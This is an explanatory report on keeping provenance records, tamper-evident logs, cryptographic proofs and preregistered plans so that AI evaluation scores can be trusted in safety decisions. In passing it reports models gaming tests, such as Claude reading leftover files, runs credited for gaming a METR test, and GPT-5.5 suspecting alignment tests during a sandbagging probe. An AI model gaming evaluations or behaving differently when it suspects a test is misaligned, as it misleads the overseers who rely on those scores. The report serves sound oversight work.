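# Provenance records and review gates for AI evaluation results used in development decisions

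## How evaluation results reach decisions, and why a score is not yet evidence

An AI evaluation is a test that gives an AI system tasks or situations and scores what it does. Some measure capability, such as skill at hacking. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AI developers still do much of this testing themselves. They use the results to steer training, decide on safeguards and releases, and tell the public how safe a model is.

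AI systems now do a good deal of the testing work, including grading answers, summarising results and sometimes repairing the test software. The developer Anthropic, for example, had its model Claude Opus 4.6 debug its own tests. A score can therefore influence a decision before any person has checked how it was produced. Two devices address this problem. A provenance record is a structured account of what was tested, how, with which versions, and what was later derived from the result. A review gate stops a result from affecting a decision or a public claim until a named person has approved it. Neither is standard yet. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

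### From a run to a percentage

In an invented example, a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards once a model passes 40% of its runs on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm. The developer records 90 passes in 200 runs, or 45%, which is above the threshold.

The testers first choose a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from a particular point in training. They place it in a harness, the software around the model in a test, which includes its tools, prompts, memory and retry rules. The harness gives the model a task, and each attempt at a task is a run. During the run, the harness writes a transcript, the full record of prompts, tool calls, outputs and any visible reasoning. A scorer, which may be code, a person or a language model (an AI grader), then gives the run a score. Finally, a script divides passes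 by runs and posts the pass rate, here 45%, on a dashboard.

These terms vary between organisations. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for a run and "grader" for any scorer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, uses "LLM-as-a-judge" for an AI grader. Only the labels differ, but Anthropic's version also notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together, so the 45% applies only to this checkpoint in this harness.

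*TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated user talks with the model under test, measured the effect of one part of the harness by swapping only the language model behind the simulated user in 100 scenarios. One tested model's pass rate fell from 38% to 34%, and none of the four changed by more than that. The drop amounts to four scenarios, so some of it may be chance. Still, a four-point drop in the invented result would be eight runs, and that result is only ten runs above the line.

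### What rests on the number

The clearest statement by a developer of what depends on such scores is Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published on 13 November. Anthropic lists the decision whether a model is ready to deploy, the choice of safeguards that ship with it, and the focus of the next round of safety training and research. It is just as direct about public claims. When the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". (Anthropic is writing about tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, so a capability test like the invented one falls outside its definition. The dependence on the score is the same.)

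Evaluation results affect training decisions first, and these are the easiest to undo. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks signs of misbehaviour during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and uses them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause training. If the signal was wrong, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, losing the computing time spent since, though this is harder once other teams have built on the later version. A change in score also may not be the effect of a change in training. Business Standard reports that Anthropic, in a November post, asked developers to separate tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular intervention changed that behaviour.

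A second use is judging whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, where the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. If the developer wrongly concludes that the model has crossed it, it adds safeguards it did not need and can relax them later. If it wrongly concludes the opposite, a dangerous model runs with weak safeguards, and the developer may discover the mistake only when someone misuses the model. Real thresholds are also rarely as precise as 40%. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's documentation for those models, the blogger thezvi called the company's marginal risk assessments "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have triggered its second biology threshold. The blogger also conceded that most of these decisions turn out well. But when nobody has set a number in advance, a later reader has only the record of who judged what, and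 why.

Before deciding whether to release a model, developers go through a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR. A bad enough result can postpone the launch. After release, a developer can switch off a model it serves from its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) it has published. In either case, it cannot undo what users have already done with the model.

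Finally, results support public claims and change policy. In February 2026 Anthropic set a public goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks, ways around a model's safeguards, that would match what its bug bounty participants could find together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September, and used that comparison to declare the goal complete in October. A company can correct a web page in minutes, but it cannot reach everyone who has already relied on the old text.

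No developer claims to base decisions on a single score. OpenAI says it combines evaluation results with observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments, and adversarial testing. This limits the harm from one wrong score, provided the other evidence does not have the same flaw. Two tests that use the same faulty scorer, for example, can give matching results that are both wrong.

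### What must hold before 45% means "crossed"

For the invented result to support the claim that the model has crossed the threshold, at least the following must be true:

- All 200 runs used the checkpoint that the decision concerns, and the model was in working order. Providers sometimes serve a degraded version, for instance because they have compressed it, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns.
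- All 200 were final runs. The Network asks evaluators to tag logs so that nobody confuses a debugging run with a final one, and to tune prompts on different tasks from those that produce the reported score.
- The 200 is complete. Nobody dropped crashed runs or repeated failures until they passed.
- The harness neither blocked the model nor helped it. In some internal tests Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading files left over from earlier attempts.
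- The scorer was right often enough.
- The policy's 40% and the dashboard's 45% are the same quantity.
- The gap is larger than chance would easily produce.
- The tasks stand for the dangerous capability that the policy is about.

Some of these can be put into numbers. For the scorer, *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of safety in everyday conversations, gives a rough figure. It compared 300 verdicts by an AI grader, Claude Opus 5.5, with human judgement, and 269 matched on safety (89.7%). The same error rate over 200 runs would mean about 21 wrong verdicts. If these were split equally between false passes and false failures, the total would hardly change. If false passes outnumbered false failures by eleven, the true count would be 79, or 39.5%, and the threshold would not have been crossed. The grader in the invented test could be more or less accurate than that one, and the developer will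 not know until someone checks a sample of its verdicts.

A score can be meaningfully compared with a threshold only if both measure the same quantity, because different ways of counting successes give very different percentages for the same model. Suppose every task is equally hard and each run succeeds 45% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in three attempts is then 1 − 0.55³, about 83%, and the chance of three successes in a row is 0.45³, about 9%.

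A result of 90 passes in 200 runs has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 52%. A model whose true rate was exactly 40% would produce 90 or more passes about one time in twelve. If the policy's 40% threshold applies to the observed score, the model has crossed it. If it applies to the underlying rate, the evidence suggests that the model has crossed it but is not conclusive, and a cautious developer would probably add the safeguards while running more tests. The interval is usually wider when the runs include repeated attempts at the same few tasks, because those attempts are not independent. In its statistical guidance, AI 800-3, NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can separate variation between tasks from variation between attempts. NIST tested them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks and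 found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### Provenance, reproducibility, validity, approval

Asking whether an evaluation result is good combines four questions that need separate answers. Provenance is which checkpoint, harness, scorer and people produced the result. Reproducibility is whether someone else with the same materials would get about the same number. Validity is whether the score measures what the claim is about. Approval is whether a person entitled to accept the result for this purpose has done so.

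A result can be well documented and reproducible and still be worthless as evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. Anthropic recounts that one of its researchers then found a scorer that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", along with ambiguous instructions and some tasks that nobody could have reproduced exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. A flawless log of the original test would not have corrected the first score. Another team using the same broken scorer would have got a similarly low score and taken the agreement as confirmation. Scorers can also err in the model's favour by crediting runs that game the test. Not crediting such runs was enough to halve an estimate for GPT-5.4 by the evaluation nonprofit METR.

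The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science divides validity into construct validity (whether the test measures the concept) and external validity (whether results carry over from test conditions to the real world). Anthropic's November post gives an example of a construct validity problem. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, reports that the company regards declining to engage with a user in crisis as a failure in itself. The biochemist Batalis (2026) gives a case closer to the invented evaluation in *What Did We Actually Measure?*. A model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols may still be unable to help someone whose experiment has failed. The finding about planted errors can be sound, but a threshold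 decision about real-world help would need further evidence.

Provenance can be wrong even when the benchmark is sound, as happened in the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A system card is the report that accompanies a new model. The card's chart for the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-1 showed scores from the public test set instead of the semi-private set. The card also said that the model had trained only on the benchmark's public training set, but the training data also included public test questions. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes both corrections. Someone had presumably approved the card with these errors in it.

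Approval is the easiest of the four to mistake for one of the others. Anthropic has a rule against taking scores at face value until someone has examined the details and read some transcripts, which is a check on validity. The engineer who reads the transcripts may be right that 45% is sound but have no authority to declare the threshold crossed. An executive with that authority may sign without asking about the transcripts, but signing doesn't make the score more valid.

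### How an unchecked score spreads

Suppose nobody has checked the invented 45%. On Monday it appears on a dashboard, next to the number of runs and a link to the transcripts. On Wednesday an AI system drafts the weekly summary and writes that the model exceeds the capability threshold, but leaves out the sample size. A month later someone copies that sentence into the system card. The next model's team takes 45% as its baseline and reports progress against it. The four documents are now consistent, but they all rest on one test that no person has checked.

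Details tend to get lost as results are reported. NPR found that system cards can include little about how developers reached their results. Short public summaries leave out even more. On its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as "substantially more even-handed" than Sonnet 5, based on scores of 97.9% and 86.2% through its programming interface. The same passage reports that the newer model acknowledged other points of view slightly less often through that interface. A comparison like this needs both scores to be sound. If the 86.2% were too low, the real improvement would be smaller, however carefully the testers had measured the new model.

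Baselines fail in practice as well. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a blog post by a company that sells evaluation software, recounts a case from an Anthropic engineer. A newer model seemed much better than an older one on a database task. The newer model tended to limit how many rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When the engineer fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared.

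Developers also use old results directly in arguments about new models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other claims, that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This is reasonable as one part of an argument, but any mistake in the earlier assessments carries over. OpenAI also cautions that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

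Many unchecked scores will turn out to be nearly right. When Anthropic re-examined Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, an improved pipeline flagged 11 unintended solutions. Anthropic reran those problems with the leaks removed, and eight of the answers were still correct. It lowered the published score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anyone who had copied the old score into a comparison would have had to notice the update in a changelog.

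## Recording where a result came from

A month after the invented 45% appeared on the dashboard, an engineer on the next model's team wonders whether she can use it as a baseline. If the testers kept a provenance record, she can look up which checkpoint they tested, how long they let it work and what they did about runs that crashed. Without one, she has to piece this together from old messages and configuration files, and some of it will be gone. Most of the record takes little effort to make during the test, because the harness already has the values.

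### The fields, and the mistake each one prevents

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) lists what a report should contain when outsiders test a frontier model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), gives a similar list for evaluators in general. The table below combines most of their items with a few that matter more inside a company. All its entries come from the invented example.

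| Field | Invented entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim under test | Capability with the strongest credible set-up | Someone reads a score from a model comparison as the limit of what the model can do |
| Model and checkpoint | Checkpoint 7, hash of the weights, number format, reasoning setting | The decision concerns one version and the score another |
| Harness | Version 3.2, with its tools, prompts and memory rules | A change in the software looks like a change in the model |
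| Task set | Version 5, 200 tasks, one scored run each | Two scores share a benchmark's name but come from different tasks |
| Scorer | Version 11; for an AI grader, also its model and prompt | Stricter or looser grading looks like a change in the model |
| Safeguards | Off; no refusals | A refusal counts as inability |
| Budget | 10 million tokens per run, no retries after a failure | A model that ran out of budget looks incapable |
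| Seeds and sampling settings | Seed and temperature for each run | Nobody can separate chance from a real difference |
| Run count | 212 started, 12 crashed, 200 scored | Dropped runs move the pass rate unnoticed |
| People and AI systems | Engineer, reviewer, AI grader, AI summariser, funder | Nobody knows whom to ask, or who had an interest in the result |
| Transcripts | Location and hash of all 212 | Nobody can check the scores |

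(Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Temperature controls how random its choices are. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, explained below.)

The claim comes first because it determines which harness is right. OpenAI distinguishes tests of what a model can do at its best, comparisons of models under equal conditions, and tests of whether safeguards withstand an attack. Using the same standard harness for every model suits a comparison, but that harness may lack a feature that one model needs to finish the task. The invented policy concerns capability, so a score from such a comparison could be too low mainly because of the harness.

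The name of a model or benchmark often doesn't identify the exact version used. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how organisations report results, found sources that call a model "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". Benchmark names can be just as unclear. In the paper's example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on the advanced part of a subset called MATH-500, as reported by one outside organisation.

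Refusals can distort a score even when no one makes an error. Suppose the testers had left the safeguards on and 20 of the 110 failures were refusals. The model would then have passed 90 of the 180 tasks it attempted, or 50%. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples were affected by refusals, which lets a reader do this calculation.

The run count allows a similar check on the twelve crashes. Counting them all as failures gives a pass rate of 90 out of 212, or 42.5%, and counting them all as passes gives 102 out of 212, or 48.1%. Both rates are above 40%, so leaving out the crashes cannot have moved the score across that line. If the testers had instead dropped 26 failures without reporting them, the true pass rate would have been 90 out of 226, or 39.8%, which is below 40%.

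A seed fixes the random choices in a run, but it does not guarantee the same transcript. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on proving what a model wrote, points out that ordinary floating-point results change with the software kernel and with how many requests the machine handles together, and that one changed token alters everything after it. The seed is worth keeping for debugging, but testers still need repeated runs to measure variation.

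The playbook describes a test by Apollo Research in which GPT-5.5 had reason to believe that high scores might lead to unlearning or block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it was not holding back. But when Apollo's reviewers read its reasoning, they found that in 52% of those samples it showed moderate or stronger signs of suspecting an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. A record of the scores without the transcripts would have omitted this second finding.

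### Same model, ten times the budget

The token budget may be the easiest setting to leave out, and changing it can affect a result more than chance plausibly could. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. OpenAI reports that raising the budget in AISI's tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget tested.

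Read as a relative gain, 59% is the difference between 28% and 45%. A developer that gave the invented model a tenth of its budget might therefore have recorded 28% and concluded that the model was well below the threshold. Nobody would have made a mistake in running or scoring the test. (The 59% is the largest gain in one set of cyber tests, where success is easy to verify, so it can't serve as a correction factor elsewhere.)

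When a score is still rising with budget, OpenAI advises evaluators to describe it as performance under that harness and budget, and to present it as a lower bound. If a policy sets a threshold of 40%, a score above that at 10 million tokens is enough to act on, since a larger budget would be unlikely to lower it. A score below 40% shows only that the model did not reach the threshold with 10 million tokens, and a determined attacker may be willing to use more.

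An attacker may also try repeatedly. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 45% of the time needs 2.2 attempts on average, and one that succeeds 5% of the time needs 20. If each attempt cost $50, the second model would cost $1,000 per success, which is little protection against someone planning serious harm.

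Harness changes have similar effects. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which keeps the relevant parts of a long interaction and discards the rest. METR wants its estimates to be comparable across models, so it reported its move from the Vivaria testing framework to Inspect and re-evaluated models in the new framework. A team can only do this if it knows which framework produced each of its old scores.

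### Writing the record as a graph

A list of fields describes one test, but not what people later made from the result, such as the weekly summary and the sentence in the system card. PROV, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, covers both. In PROV, an entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a dataset or a score. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent, such as a person, an organisation or a piece of software, bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

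PROV also defines relations between these, and has a notation for writing them down. Here is a shortened version of the invented record:

```
entity(checkpoint-7, [sha256="9f2c..."])
entity(harness-3.2)
entity(tasks-v5)
entity(scorer-v11)
entity(plan-41)
entity(transcripts)
entity(pass-rate, [passes=90, scored=200, crashed=12])
entity(weekly-summary)
entity(card-sentence)
agent(engineer)
agent(summary-model)

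activity(testing, -, -, [tokensPerRun=10000000, safeguards="off"])
used(testing, checkpoint-7, -)
used(testing, harness-3.2, -)
used(testing, tasks-v5, -)
wasAssociatedWith(testing, engineer, plan-41)
wasGeneratedBy(transcripts, testing, -)

activity(scoring)
used(scoring, transcripts, -)
used(scoring, scorer-v11, -)
wasGeneratedBy(pass-rate, scoring, -)
wasDerivedFrom(pass-rate, transcripts)

activity(summarising)
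used(summarising, pass-rate, -)
wasAssociatedWith(summarising, summary-model, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(summary-model, engineer)
wasGeneratedBy(weekly-summary, summarising, -)
wasDerivedFrom(weekly-summary, pass-rate)
wasDerivedFrom(card-sentence, weekly-summary)
```

The dashes stand for omitted optional details, mostly times. Each relation points back towards its origin. A reader who doubts the sentence in the system card can follow "wasDerivedFrom" to the weekly summary, then to the pass rate, and then to the transcripts. The "actedOnBehalfOf" line records that an AI system wrote the summary and that a particular engineer is responsible for it. In "wasAssociatedWith(testing, engineer, plan-41)", the third item is the plan the engineer was following, which matters when someone asks which runs the team meant to make.

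In PROV, whoever writes the record has to state each derivation, because an activity's use of an entity does not imply that its output derives from that entity. The record here has no derivation linking the pass rate to the scorer, so an engineer who discovers a fault in scorer version 11 must search the "used" lines as well as the derivations to find the affected scores. Since an entity has fixed aspects, a corrected pass rate should be a new entity derived from the old one. Overwriting the old one would leave the system card's sentence linked to a number it was not based on.

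PROV supplies a vocabulary and some consistency rules. An engineer can write a false statement in it as easily as a true one.

### What public records leave out

Evaluation Cards, a system built by Reuel and colleagues, gathers public results from leaderboards, testing frameworks and contributors, and checks which details came with them. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results (101,843 in the paper's abstract, 101,955 in its body). The results span 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 48,698 of these (96.5%) were missing at least one setting from a minimal list needed to repeat the test.

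That leaves 3.5%, which is consistent with the EvalEval Coalition's guide to the same system, *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, which reports that only about 3% of scores have complete set-up documentation. Documentation counts as complete if it gives the temperature and the maximum number of tokens, plus the harness, plan and limits when the test involves an agent. The seed and hardware are not required, so even a score with complete documentation may be hard to reproduce. The plan and limits were missing for every agent test.

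These figures cover only what reached a public database in structured form. A setting that a developer mentioned only in an appendix could count as missing, and companies surely know more about their own tests than they publish. But outside evaluators' entries in the same database were somewhat more complete. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported, the outside evaluators filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers filled in 0.0%.

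The missing settings matter most when results disagree. Of 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 contained results that differed by more than the 5% threshold Reuel and colleagues chose. Some of these differences will be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error. Without the settings, a reader can't tell how much is due to chance and how much to, for example, a larger token budget.

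There are good reasons to withhold some details, but they don't apply to settings such as temperature or token limit. ISED would withhold dangerous questions and answers, methods for getting around safeguards, and enough test questions that developers can't train on them all. It suggests giving more detail to governments and other trusted bodies than to the public, and giving developers the detailed findings they need to fix a problem.

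A public score also needs context about the people behind it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides a template for recording who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, the auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and limitations, and say what would make the result obsolete.

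Both schemes record what the test measured and how, but Evaluation Cards is much more specific about settings and traces a score to the benchmark split and metric. Its provenance signal shows whether the developer, a third party or a collaboration did the work, while an Audit Card covers the testers' expertise, funding and conflicts of interest. Software fills in most of an Evaluation Card from existing data. People have to write an Audit Card, which takes longer but lets them explain, for example, why the testers thought 10 million tokens was enough.

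Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, rating each item from 0 to 2 for thoroughness. The averages were 1.25 for scope, 1.15 for methods, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection and payment. A reader of these reports could usually learn what the evaluators tested but seldom whether they had been able to test it properly. The invented record needs fields for both, because its 45% would mean something different if the testers had been unable to switch off the safeguards or had been given two days.

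### Making later changes visible

A complete record is of little use if someone can alter it after a decision goes wrong. Preventing every alteration is difficult, but standard tools can make alterations detectable. The basic tool is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash.

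1. When a run ends, the harness computes the hash of its transcript. After the last run it writes all these hashes into the provenance record, and then computes the hash of the record itself.
2. The engineer signs that hash with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record.
3. The signed hash goes into an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not change or delete them. Each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. In symbols, hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", so each hash depends on every earlier entry.
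4. At regular intervals, the log's operator sends the newest hash to someone outside the organisation, such as an auditor.

Suppose somebody wants the record to show 79 passes instead of 90, which would put the model below the threshold. Changing the score file changes its hash, which no longer matches the record. Changing the record as well invalidates the signature. Someone with access to the private key can sign the changed record, but the log still holds the old entry. The log's operator could replace that entry and recompute all the later ones to make the log consistent, but its newest hash would still differ from the one the auditor received last Friday.

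The log therefore needs a copy held outside the organisation that runs it. Without one, it protects against intruders and careless colleagues but not against the organisation itself.

Checking every entry in a large log is slow, so operators usually arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each node is the hash of the two below it. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million entries then takes about 20 hashes.

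A developer can also publish the hash of a dangerous transcript while keeping the text private. If the developer later shows the text to a government institute, the institute can recompute the hash to confirm that the text is the original. Short entries need random text added before hashing, because otherwise they are easy to guess. For example, a 200-run test has only 201 possible pass counts, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches.

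### Proving that the test ran as described

A signature identifies who vouches for a record. If the signer is the developer, an outsider still has only the developer's word that the runs took place. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint on checking commercial AI services, calls a signed receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs are both meant to provide evidence that doesn't depend only on the developer's word.

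*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment, a hardware-backed enclosure that isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot interfere. The hardware first signs a measurement of the software it has loaded. Once the developer and the auditor have checked this signature, the developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test code and questions, all encrypted. The program runs the test and releases only a single aggregate result, so neither party sees the other's files. The hardware then signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, code and data to that result, and the statement goes into a public log.

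The prototype ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B compressed to 4 bits, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 2.2 times as much as running the same model outside the enclosure. The paper reports that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor (GPU), but its price table lists the GPU at $0.12, which implies about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the ratio for an ordinary processor without the enclosure.

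Speed is a bigger obstacle. At 1.84 tokens per second, a hypothetical run that generates 10 million tokens would take about 63 days. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, a gap large enough to matter near a threshold. Schnabl and colleagues expect that hardware with protected GPUs would reduce the overhead to perhaps five times and could run the original model, but they have not built that version. Everyone involved would still have to trust the hardware's maker.

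A cryptographic proof removes that dependence. A zkSNARK is a short proof that someone ran a computation correctly, and it reveals nothing about the inputs they want to keep private. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to benchmarks. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on each question, and produces a proof that a model with that hash gave the answer. Together, the proofs support the score, and a user can later ask for a proof that the same model produced a particular reply.

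In 2024, proving inference was feasible only for toy models. One inference by a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds to prove and 2.69 seconds to verify. In early 2026, *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reported a proving time of about 14 seconds for a model of similar size on a laptop. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate of 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model, and judged such proofs impractical. That estimate assumed a separate proof for each token, whereas newer systems can prove a long sequence together.

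Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference, in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it runs at about 110 tokens per second on one GPU, with a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 17 billion parameters per token. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check. Solberg's system, Sable, works at a similar scale with smaller models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, for comparison.

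| System | Model size (parameters) | Proving time | Cost relative to ordinary running | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 249 times | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion active | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, from its throughput | 72 to 94 times | Help Net Security |

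The ratios use different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but they suggest that money is no longer the main obstacle. The 200 invented runs would use at most two billion tokens. Proving them at FlashProve's speed would take one GPU about 210 days, or 210 GPUs about a day. But FlashProve handles contexts of at most 1,024 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), and the longest sequence Solberg reports has 16,384. An agent working through millions of tokens usually needs far more context than either at each step.

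The proof also covers a slightly different model from the one users get, because FlashProve and Sable both replace floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. In Solberg's test, the whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, the whole-number versions' accuracy was within 1.7 points of the originals' on standard benchmarks. The practical difference may therefore be small, but in a long agent run, small differences have many chances to affect the result. Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public because, unlike FlashProve, it does not keep the weights secret. By default, he writes, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a given text, with an optional, looser check for a whole reply.

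Some methods use less compute by checking only part of the computation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens those along one path through the network, which takes about 12 milliseconds to verify. Song checks random samples of the computation, so the provider can keep serving the model as usual. At his default settings, though, a provider could skip just under half the work on every response and still pass. That may be acceptable for catching a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but it is weak support for a pass rate five points above a threshold.

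For evaluations, proving only some of the runs may be more practical. South and colleagues describe a scheme in which the provider answers at once and later produces proofs for the cases that someone challenges. Suppose a developer replaced 11 passing transcripts in the invented test with fabricated failures, reducing the passes from 90 to 79. An auditor who demanded proofs for 20 of the 200 runs, chosen at random, would have about a 70% chance of picking at least one fabrication, or about 92% with 40 runs.

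### Sound tests and missing runs

Logs, signatures, enclosures and proofs cannot establish that a test was any good. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attested evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Anthropic could have proved every step of its first CORE-Bench test without discovering the faulty scorer. The proofs in FlashProve and Sable also cover only the model's output, not the harness or the scorer. The trusted-hardware design runs the test code inside the enclosure and includes the code's hash in the signed statement, so an auditor can show exactly which scorer produced a result, even if that scorer was faulty.

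These tools also don't cover runs that nobody logged. Suppose the invented model's true pass rate is 45% and its developer would prefer a score below 40%. A batch of 200 independent runs scores below 40% about 7% of the time. If the developer runs ten such batches, it has about an even chance of getting at least one that scores that low. It can then log and sign that batch, prove every token in it, and delete the other nine.

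An engineer who sees a surprising score looks for a bug, finds something to adjust and runs the test again. If she looks harder for bugs when the score is inconvenient, the final numbers will be biased towards convenient results, even if she means well and each repair is reasonable.

The remedy is to register runs before they start. Clinical researchers do much the same when they register a trial before enrolling patients. For the invented evaluation it could work like this:

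1. Before the first run, the engineer writes the plan (plan-41 in the PROV record). It names the checkpoint, harness, task set, scorer and budget, and sets the number of runs, the rule for excluding crashes and the calculation that will be compared with 40%.
2. She signs the plan and enters its hash in the append-only log, whose newest hash then goes to the auditor. From then on she can't change the plan without leaving a trace.
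3. The harness refuses to load the model without a plan number. It logs the start of each run before sending the first prompt, and gives the run the next number in sequence.
4. At the end, every start needs an outcome: scored, crashed or stopped, with a reason. With 212 starts and 200 scores, twelve runs need an explanation.

A second batch then requires a second plan, and anyone reading the log will see both. The engineer can still fix a bug and rerun the test, but she must also report the original score. Debugging runs get their own label before anyone sees the results, so no one can later relabel a disappointing final run as a debugging run.

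Evaluators have barely begun to link published results to registered plans. Reuel and colleagues include a field for such a link, and it is filled in for 0.0% of the benchmarks in their data. They left decisions made before a run, such as commitments to a protocol, mostly to separate registration systems because those decisions seldom leave a trace in published results. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what developers do internally.

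Registration covers only the runs that pass through the registered harness. Someone with a copy of the weights can test them on another machine first and register a plan once the results look favourable. A company can make this harder by comparing the test log with its records of who loaded the weights and where. If checkpoint 7 ran on a cluster for six hours on a Sunday and no plan accounts for it, somebody should ask why. An outsider making the same check would need the machine records as well as the test log, and developers have so far been reluctant to share even far less than that.

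## When AI systems build, run or grade the evaluation

The hypothetical record names one engineer, but AI systems may have done most of the work. One model could have written the tasks, another fixed the scorer the night before the test, and a third graded all 200 transcripts. This saves days of labour, but a later reader can't tell which parts of the result a person has looked at.

### Tagging each contribution

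An AI system can enter the chain at six points, from writing the tasks to drafting the claim. A provenance record can carry a tag for each one, naming the model, what it did and what a person did to check it. A month after the invented test, the tags might look like this:

| Step | Tag | A check that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | Model A drafted 120 of the 200 tasks; unchecked | A specialist attempts a sample, looking for tasks that are impossible, ambiguous or too easy |
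| Repairing test code | Checkpoint 7 turned scorer 10 into scorer 11; the engineer read the change | She runs both versions on the same transcripts and examines every verdict that differs |
| Running tests | Model B played a colleague in some tasks; unchecked | Someone searches its messages for hints about the answer |
| Grading | Model C, with prompt 4, graded 200 runs; unchecked | Two people label a sample without seeing its verdicts |
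| Summarising | The summary model wrote the weekly summary; unchecked | The engineer compares the summary with the record |
| Drafting the claim | A person copied the summary model's sentence; unchecked | A reviewer traces the sentence back to the transcripts |

"Unchecked" has to be an acceptable entry. Otherwise people will write "reviewed", which could mean that someone labelled 60 transcripts or glanced at a chart. The tag should also state whether the model is the same as the one under test, another from the same family, or one from a different developer.

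Tags need to stay attached to anything derived from the result. A person copied the sentence into the invented system card, but whether it is true still depends on Model C's verdicts. A reader who looked only at the last step would think a person had produced the claim.

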